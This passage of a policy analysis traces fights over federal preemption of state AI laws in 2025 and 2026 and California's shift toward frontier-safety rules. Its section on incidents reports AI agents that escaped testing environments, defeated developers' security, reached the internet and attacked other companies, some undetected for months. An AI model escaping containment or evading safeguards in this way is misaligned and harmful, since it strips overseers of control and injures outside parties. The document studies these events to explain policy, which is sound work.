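The Senate version would have cut federal funds for states that kept enforcing their AI rules. It covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems used beyond a single state, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senators disagreed about how much money states could lose. The Senate's parliamentarian wanted the text to make clear that only $500 million in new funding was at stake,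 while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the bill put $42 billion in broadband money at risk.

Supporters said that conflicting state laws were slowing American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". But the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

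On 27 June, 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders asking them to remove the budget bill's restriction on state AI laws. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American AI dominance, but said they could not support losing "states' powers to protect our citizens". They cited modest laws, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement to disclose when someone is dealing with AI. They did not defend liability for developers or duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so the letter is evidence that they supported state authority, but not that they supported strict regulation.

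Cruz tried to save the moratorium by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Their compromise would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on copying musicians' voices, which is an important issue in Nashville. Critics noted that a law could still have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support, saying the text could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She was willing to let Congress override state laws only after it passed its own protections for children and privacy (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

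Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed. Since 52 of the 53 Republicans voted yes, the gap between the parties was about two percentage points. A few hours later, the Senate passed the rest of the budget bill by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking a tie, according to Inside Privacy.

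The lopsided vote makes senators look more opposed to the moratorium than they were. Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also said it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The governors' letter and Blackburn's withdrawal are better evidence of a split among Republicans, because both came before senators knew the outcome.

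### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, and Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, sought to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They wanted to head off new rules in New York and California, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

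Opposition again came from both parties. More than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter against the plan. So did 36 state and territorial attorneys general, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. They included the attorneys general of Republican-led Idaho, Indiana, Louisiana, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah, as well as those of California, Illinois and New York. In their letter, the attorneys general warned about scams, deepfakes and AI's risks to children and older people.

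On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Leaders dropped the provision without a separate vote, so there is no count of how many Republicans opposed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) describes several Republican lawmakers and governors as fiercely opposed to it.

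### Trump's December 2025 order

Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that companies needed "a central source of approval" instead of going to California, New York and other states. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law by itself, so Trump had to use indirect methods.

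| Method | What Trump ordered |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws |
| A list of laws | The commerce secretary must identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days |
| Broadband money | States with laws on the list lose some remaining funds, as far as federal law allows |
| Other grants | Agencies must consider requiring states not to pass or enforce such laws |
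| Federal rules | The communications regulator must consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws |
| Consumer law | The trade regulator must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI alter "truthful outputs" |
| Legislation | Two White House advisers must draft a national framework for Congress |

The law firm Baker Botts estimates that about $21 billion in broadband money is at risk. A state could therefore lose money for a popular programme if its governor signs an AI law, even if no court ever finds the law invalid.

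Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to "produce false results". That reading is questionable because the act required reasonable care and did not tell companies what answers their models should give. In 2026 the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against the act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration was still citing the act in a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws, two months after Colorado had repealed it.

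The order also contains an exception for child safety, which the White House added after circulating a draft, as Tech Policy Press notes. The exception only stops the two advisers from asking Congress to preempt child-safety laws, though some accounts treat it as a general exemption for them. It does not prevent the task force from suing over such a law or the commerce secretary from listing one. The White House's opposition to a Utah bill two months later was therefore hard to reconcile with the spirit of the exception but did not violate its terms.

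### Utah's HB 286

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google for five years, spoke against the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, calling ten years "a lifetime in technology". On 19 January 2026 he introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in the state's Republican-controlled legislature.

The bill resembled the California and New York frontier laws but added child safety provisions. It would have required developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing serious risks and protecting children, and to report serious safety incidents. It would also have barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. PPC Land reports a maximum penalty of $1 million. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, stressed that the bill created no new agency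 and gave individuals no right to sue.

A committee unanimously approved Utah's HB 286. Then, on 12 February, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican leader of Utah's Senate. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

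The White House did not identify any provision it disliked or cite a legal problem. The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, said officials had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked. According to a Model Republic commentary, officials spoke to Fiefia several times and told him that no changes would make the bill acceptable. Hochul's complaints about the RAISE Act were also vague, but she gave its sponsors a text she would sign, which the White House did not do for Fiefia.

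Republican legislators from other states protested in a joint letter, saying they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressuring lawmakers to drop bills on the risks of leading AI companies, the law firm Mintz (2026) reports. Parents who campaign for online safety urged the governor and legislative leaders to advance HB 286. The bill consisted largely of child-safety and transparency rules. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, had considered such rules protections and distinguished them from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

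During the House debate, Fiefia described a teenager who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Fiefia blamed the company for rushing its product out and ignoring its own safety procedures. House Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means putting it on hold. It never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

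The White House probably caused the Utah bill's failure, since the bill had unanimous support in committee before the memo. But a committee is a small part of a legislature, and the House held no roll-call vote, so it is unclear whether the bill had enough votes to pass. Republican leaders could also have had their own doubts. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced in the same session, according to News From The States, so the legislature was still willing to regulate AI.

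A few months after the Utah memo, most Republicans in the Illinois House voted for SB 315, a similar frontier bill. Republican leaders in Utah could please the White House by keeping a bill from a vote, but those in Illinois could not, because Democrats controlled the agenda. Federal pressure may therefore have more effect on whether Republican-controlled legislatures vote on a bill than on how individual Republicans vote.

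### Florida and the Republican split

Florida Republicans, like Utah's, could not agree on whether their state should act. Governor Ron DeSantis supported an "AI bill of rights" that included protections for children using chatbots. The state Senate passed it in the regular 2026 session, but the House, which Republicans also control, did not take it up. The bill dealt mainly with consumers and children, so it is weaker evidence about support for frontier rules than the Utah case.

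The Republicans who defended state laws were mostly governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who would have lost power under preemption. They usually talked about children, deepfakes and local control. Those pushing for preemption, such as Sacks, Scalise and Cruz, worked in Washington and shared that goal with technology companies and investors. The split may reflect the offices each side held as much as their principles.

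Child protection helped the defenders of state authority because it was hard to dismiss as "woke" regulation. Both the Cruz–Blackburn compromise and Trump's order made exceptions for it. But those exceptions also showed the limits of the alliance, since a Republican who opposes preemption to save a law on child abuse images may let Congress override a law on catastrophic risk as long as the first law survives.

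### Whether the pressure helped Democratic governors sign

Preemption gave Democratic governors a political reason to sign AI laws, since they could present themselves as protecting residents while Washington did nothing. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order, and said New York was joining California in setting a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. Pritzker signed Illinois's law the following July, despite the threat to federal funds.

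The order did not stop states in general either. Six months later, they were regulating AI increasingly often, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Their bills were narrower than before, but Levy attributes this to earlier vetoes and objections by governors, not to the order.

There is little evidence that federal pressure changed any governor's decision to sign a bill. Newsom signed SB 53 more than two months before Trump issued the order. If Hochul had mainly wanted to defy Trump, the original RAISE Act would have done that better than the weaker text she insisted on. Colorado's Polis, also a Democrat, signed a lighter law in 2026 after asking for one for two years. The dispute gave these governors a better way to explain signing a bill, but they still objected to bills they thought would burden companies too much.

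### The March 2026 framework and the bills that followed

On 20 March 2026, after HB 286 had failed, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump's order had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens, and in particular to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep general laws that protect children and prevent fraud. It also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. On these terms, the California and New York frontier laws would have been much more exposed to federal override than a state ban on AI-generated child abuse images.

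Congress has considered dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main change since 2025 is that the leading proposals to preempt state AI laws now include federal safety rules in exchange.

The first was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. It would have set federal rules on catastrophic risk and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It would also have overridden a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

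The draft had sponsors from both parties but lacked wide support. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and workers all objected, and that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal authorities somewhat stronger powers.

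In July, Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The bill would set national rules for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit requirement would be like the one in Illinois.

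A Senate draft went further in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies that want a single national standard may now have to accept from Congress the kind of duty they opposed in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

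### Where federal legislation stood in December 2026

Two other proposals addressed the dangers of much more powerful systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than humans and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

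Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a different law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

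Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic already does much of the safety work that Amodei wants to require. But a government with the power to stop risky training could also stop Anthropic's, so the company would be risking its own work to gain an advantage. Sacks's objection would be stronger if he showed that the rules would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself.

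| Proposal | Sponsors from both parties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-bill moratorium, 2025 | No, a Republican proposal | Blocked most AI regulation for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Yes, Obernolte and Trahan | Blocks regulation of model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan and others | Aims to replace a patchwork with national standards |
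| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not yet introduced when reported | Overrides state AI laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | No, Sanders and Casar | Preemption is not its main purpose |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Not a bill | Depends on how legislators write it |

None of these proposals had become law by early December, but narrower bills have done better. In January 2026, the Republican-controlled Senate passed a bill sponsored by Democrat Richard Durbin that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

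The November elections changed the bargaining again by giving Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the differences between state laws. Pending bills will expire when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then be able to bring safety rules to a vote without agreeing to preemption, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

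## How harms are described and what incidents changed

Trump's order and the failed compromise over the 2025 moratorium both exempted child-safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk. The kind of harm a bill addresses therefore seems to affect who will defend it. People often call this "framing", a term that covers three different things.

The harm named in a bill, such as unlawful discrimination or mass casualties, largely determines whom the bill regulates. People can describe the same text very differently when they argue about it. Scott Wiener presented SB 1047 as a modest measure, while opponents warned that developers could go to jail. Events can also make a harm believable, even if nobody rewrites the bill or describes it differently.

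In 2024, SB 1047's supporters had no disaster to cite. By September 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Newsom then asked for advice on some of the measures he had vetoed.

### Four descriptions of harm

| Description | Who tends to use it | Common objection | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Democrats, unions and civil rights groups | The rules burden ordinary businesses | Colorado SB 24-205, Virginia HB 2094 |
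| Catastrophe | AI researchers, safety groups and some leading developers | The harm is hypothetical, or a federal matter | SB 1047, SB 53, Illinois SB 315 |
| Harm to children | Parents' groups and officials of both parties | The rules keep children from useful tools | California's chatbot bills, Utah HB 286 |
| Lost competitiveness | Technology companies, investors and national governments | The public bears the risks | The 2025 moratorium, South Korea's and Japan's acts |

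Legislators in South Korea and Japan treated the fear of falling behind other countries as a reason to pass laws promoting AI, while those in Washington treated it as a reason to stop states from passing AI laws.

The effect of the other descriptions is hard to isolate because bills about different harms also regulate different people. In Virginia, for instance, Republicans may have objected to HB 2094's subject or to its cost.

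Describing a bill as child protection doesn't guarantee success. Utah's HB 286 included protections for children, but the White House opposed it anyway.

### What the surveys show

American voters are much less divided over AI safety than California's legislators. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). They asked people to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, and 9% chose faster development.

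That question tests the competitiveness argument fairly directly, and respondents rejected the argument by a wide margin. But the question was about rules in general, so respondents didn't have to accept a particular duty or fine, or weigh a warning that a company might leave the state.

The parties are even closer on how worried they are. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. But the earlier survey of state legislative offices showed that shared concern doesn't mean shared support for regulation.

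Support seems to depend on what the rules are for. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce: to make it accurate, to keep people safe, to reduce bias, and to promote social ideals by depicting society as it ought to be. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. People were more cautious about reducing bias and promoting social ideals, especially in Germany. In the US, political ideology mattered more for attitudes to promoting social ideals.

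This ranking resembles American roll calls, where the parties have split most widely over duties to prevent unintended discrimination. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the survey asked how AI systems should behave. A person may want a chatbot to avoid bias and still oppose a law that makes small employers test for it.

Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that SB 1047 neglected present harms. If talk of extinction makes people care less about those harms, frontier bills could weaken support for other AI laws.

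*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms.

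This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. Legislators do have a fixed amount of time, however, so one kind of bill could still crowd out another. There is little sign of that in California, where in September 2026 Newsom signed laws on children, data privacy and AI in the workplace and also ordered work on frontier safety.

None of these studies varied which party endorsed a rule, so they can't show whether a Republican who likes a safety rule would turn against it after hearing that a Democratic governor proposed it or that Trump opposed it. That could matter more now than in early 2025, because Trump and leading Democratic governors have since taken opposite sides on state AI laws.

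### Child-safety bills that Newsom vetoed and signed

Newsom's decisions on children and technology help distinguish how a bill is described from what it requires. In October 2025 he received two bills on companion chatbots, programs designed to hold humanlike conversations and form continuing relationships with users. Supporters presented both bills as ways to protect children, but he vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243.

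AB 1064, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children one of these chatbots if it was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said in his veto message that he supported the goal but feared the restrictions could lead to a total ban for minors. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly to take a break.

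On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology. The table includes the three that WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) singles out as key child-safety measures.

| Bill | Main duties or changes | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (2025) | Offer companion chatbots to children only if they can't foreseeably cause listed harms | Vetoed |
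| SB 243 (2025) | Tell users they are talking to AI where they might be misled, respond to suicidal thoughts, remind minors to take breaks | Signed |
| SB 1119 (2026) | Further protections for minors who use companion chatbots, with independent child-safety audits | Signed |
| AB 1709 (2026) | No addictive features for users under 16 on the platforms it covers, and a new advisory commission | Signed |
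| AB 226 (2026) | Stricter rules on children's data, replacing an earlier state law | Signed |

Newsom's 2025 decisions on the two chatbot bills follow the same pattern as his decisions on frontier bills. He vetoed AB 1064 and SB 1047, which would have stopped companies from releasing some products because of what those products might do. He signed SB 243 and SB 53, which instead require companies to disclose information and follow safety procedures. What a bill required of companies thus predicts his decisions in 2024 and 2025 better than the type of harm it addressed.

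The description may still have affected how strict a law he would accept. SB 1119 lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue the company. According to WilmerHale, every other AI and privacy bill from that session leaves enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. California's frontier law has no such right to sue and no audit requirement, although a catastrophe would hurt far more people.

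Legislators may find it harder to deny a remedy to an injured child than to the unidentified victims of a future disaster. A law that lets the child's family sue is also easier to write. The family can usually say which chatbot the child used and what it produced, while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

### The incidents and the September order

Newsom's change of position on frontier safety comes closest to a controlled comparison among these cases, because the same governor considered similar measures two years apart. The change began before his September order. By the end of its session on 31 August 2026, the legislature had passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. Newsom signed both in early September, though neither requires frontier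 developers to submit to an assessment.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had by then broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other websites and companies. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea.

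In an interview Politico published on 17 September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session, a meeting of the legislature outside its normal calendar on a particular subject. The next day he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on frontier safety. In its preamble, he cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. He also cited agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

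The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law on four subjects:

- placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- expanding the list of incidents companies must report to include losses of control.

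The last item matches what had just happened. In 2025, Wiener had narrowed several of SB 53's reporting duties to incidents that caused actual harm. An agent that escapes from a test might hurt nobody but still reveal a serious weakness in a company's precautions.

Newsom's language about the economy changed less than his conclusion. His 2026 order repeats the count of leading AI companies in California from his 2024 veto message. He first used the count to warn against curtailing innovation, then to argue that California's existing laws had proved growth and regulation compatible. His description of the economy alone evidently didn't determine what he decided.

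### From the November report to Becerra

The Government Operations Agency published its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The agency had consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The table compares SB 1047 with the main recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

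| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | Report of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Companies write their own protocol and must take reasonable care | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Companies must be able to shut down models they control | The same ability, verified by outsiders, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
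| AI that designs its own successor | No specific rule | State power to limit its development and use |

On all four subjects, the report goes further than the bill Newsom vetoed. It also recommends replacing SB 53's revenue test with a broader one. According to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, a company that invested heavily in AI research would count as a large developer whatever its revenue. The new test would cover well-funded companies that earn little so far, whose omission critics had identified as one of the gaps in the California and New York laws. But the main recommendations listed by Newsom's office do not include a new right to sue developers for damages, which SB 1047 would have given the attorney general.

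The limit on self-improving AI would not take effect immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that calls for a cap now, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The state would have the power to impose one but would not use it until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. Campaigners object that by then it may be too late. The agency's approach is easier to defend to companies, but it depends on officials recognising the danger in time.

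The report also leaves some difficult choices to legislators. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of favourable reactions, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report but noted that it does not settle who would select and pay the independent evaluators. This affects their independence, since an evaluator that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep the company happy.

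Newsom then struggled to turn the report into law. On 23 November, he told the Sacramento Press Club that he would love to call a special session but needed "a partner", according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly agreed to a session.

On 1 December, Newsom announced a more modest step: an executive order, to be issued the following week, so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and evaluations.

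Newsom still preferred a special session, because laws passed in one could take effect sooner. But the new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, and he leaves office in January. Wolffe thinks Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely to call any session.

### What else had changed since the veto

In explaining his 2024 veto of SB 1047, Newsom called for evidence of what AI systems could do, and the incidents provided some. They also weakened his argument that a law on the largest models might focus on the wrong models, because the agents came from leading developers, the kind of company the bill was meant to regulate. The order's request on loss-of-control reporting is the clearest sign that the incidents influenced its content.

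But Newsom's political position had also changed. In 2024 he had more than two years left as governor and would have had to deal with the consequences of SB 1047. By late 2026 he had only weeks left, and many people expected him to run for president in 2028. A departing governor can support strict rules without enforcing them or managing companies' reactions, but he also has less power to pass them. Miller (2026) reports in *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped* that Newsom's usual tactic of making late demands on the legislature failed at the end of the 2026 session.

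Kuang and Wolffe both report that public alarm had also grown. This probably gave Newsom a stronger reason to act, but public support can't be the whole explanation, since Californians polled before he vetoed SB 1047 had favoured it by more than two to one. The incidents may have mattered more by making people care more about opinions they already held than by changing those opinions.

It is also unclear exactly what voters wanted. Participants in the state's open consultation on AI most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). They volunteered, so they may not represent Californians in general. But holding companies accountable for harm sounds closer to the liability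 in SB 1047 than to any of Newsom's main recommendations.

The industry had also become less united against regulation. Newsom's order cites company leaders who wanted a slower pace and stricter rules. Their support made it harder to dismiss those rules as hostile to innovation. But WilmerHale notes that top AI executives met Trump in Washington at the end of September and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. Trump had called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

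Existing laws made stronger rules easier to propose. SB 53 already required the safety frameworks that outsiders would verify, and SB 813 had created a way to approve the verifiers. In 2024, nobody had a comparable system to build on. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law, and Newsom's veto message had said California might need to act alone in that case.

His decisions on two workplace bills suggest that his change went beyond frontier safety. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", saying that it placed unfocused notice requirements on businesses and restricted their use of automated systems too broadly. On 30 September 2026 he signed McNerney's SB 947, which has the same nickname and stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Escaped AI agents have little to do with dismissals, so they probably weren't why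 he signed it. He may have done so because the bill differed from SB 7, or because he had become more willing to regulate AI in general near the end of his term.

The incidents are still the best explanation for the timing and content of the September order. They explain Newsom's wider change less well, since it began before the order and extended to other subjects. The comparison with 2024 is also uneven, because he vetoed a bill that year and has now only endorsed recommendations. By early December he had not signed a law requiring a kill switch, evaluators inside companies or minimum safety standards.

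Becerra will probably make that decision. In November he called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work with the legislature on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Unlike Newsom, he has no past veto of similar measures to justify, but he will spend a full term dealing with the companies bound by any bill he signs.
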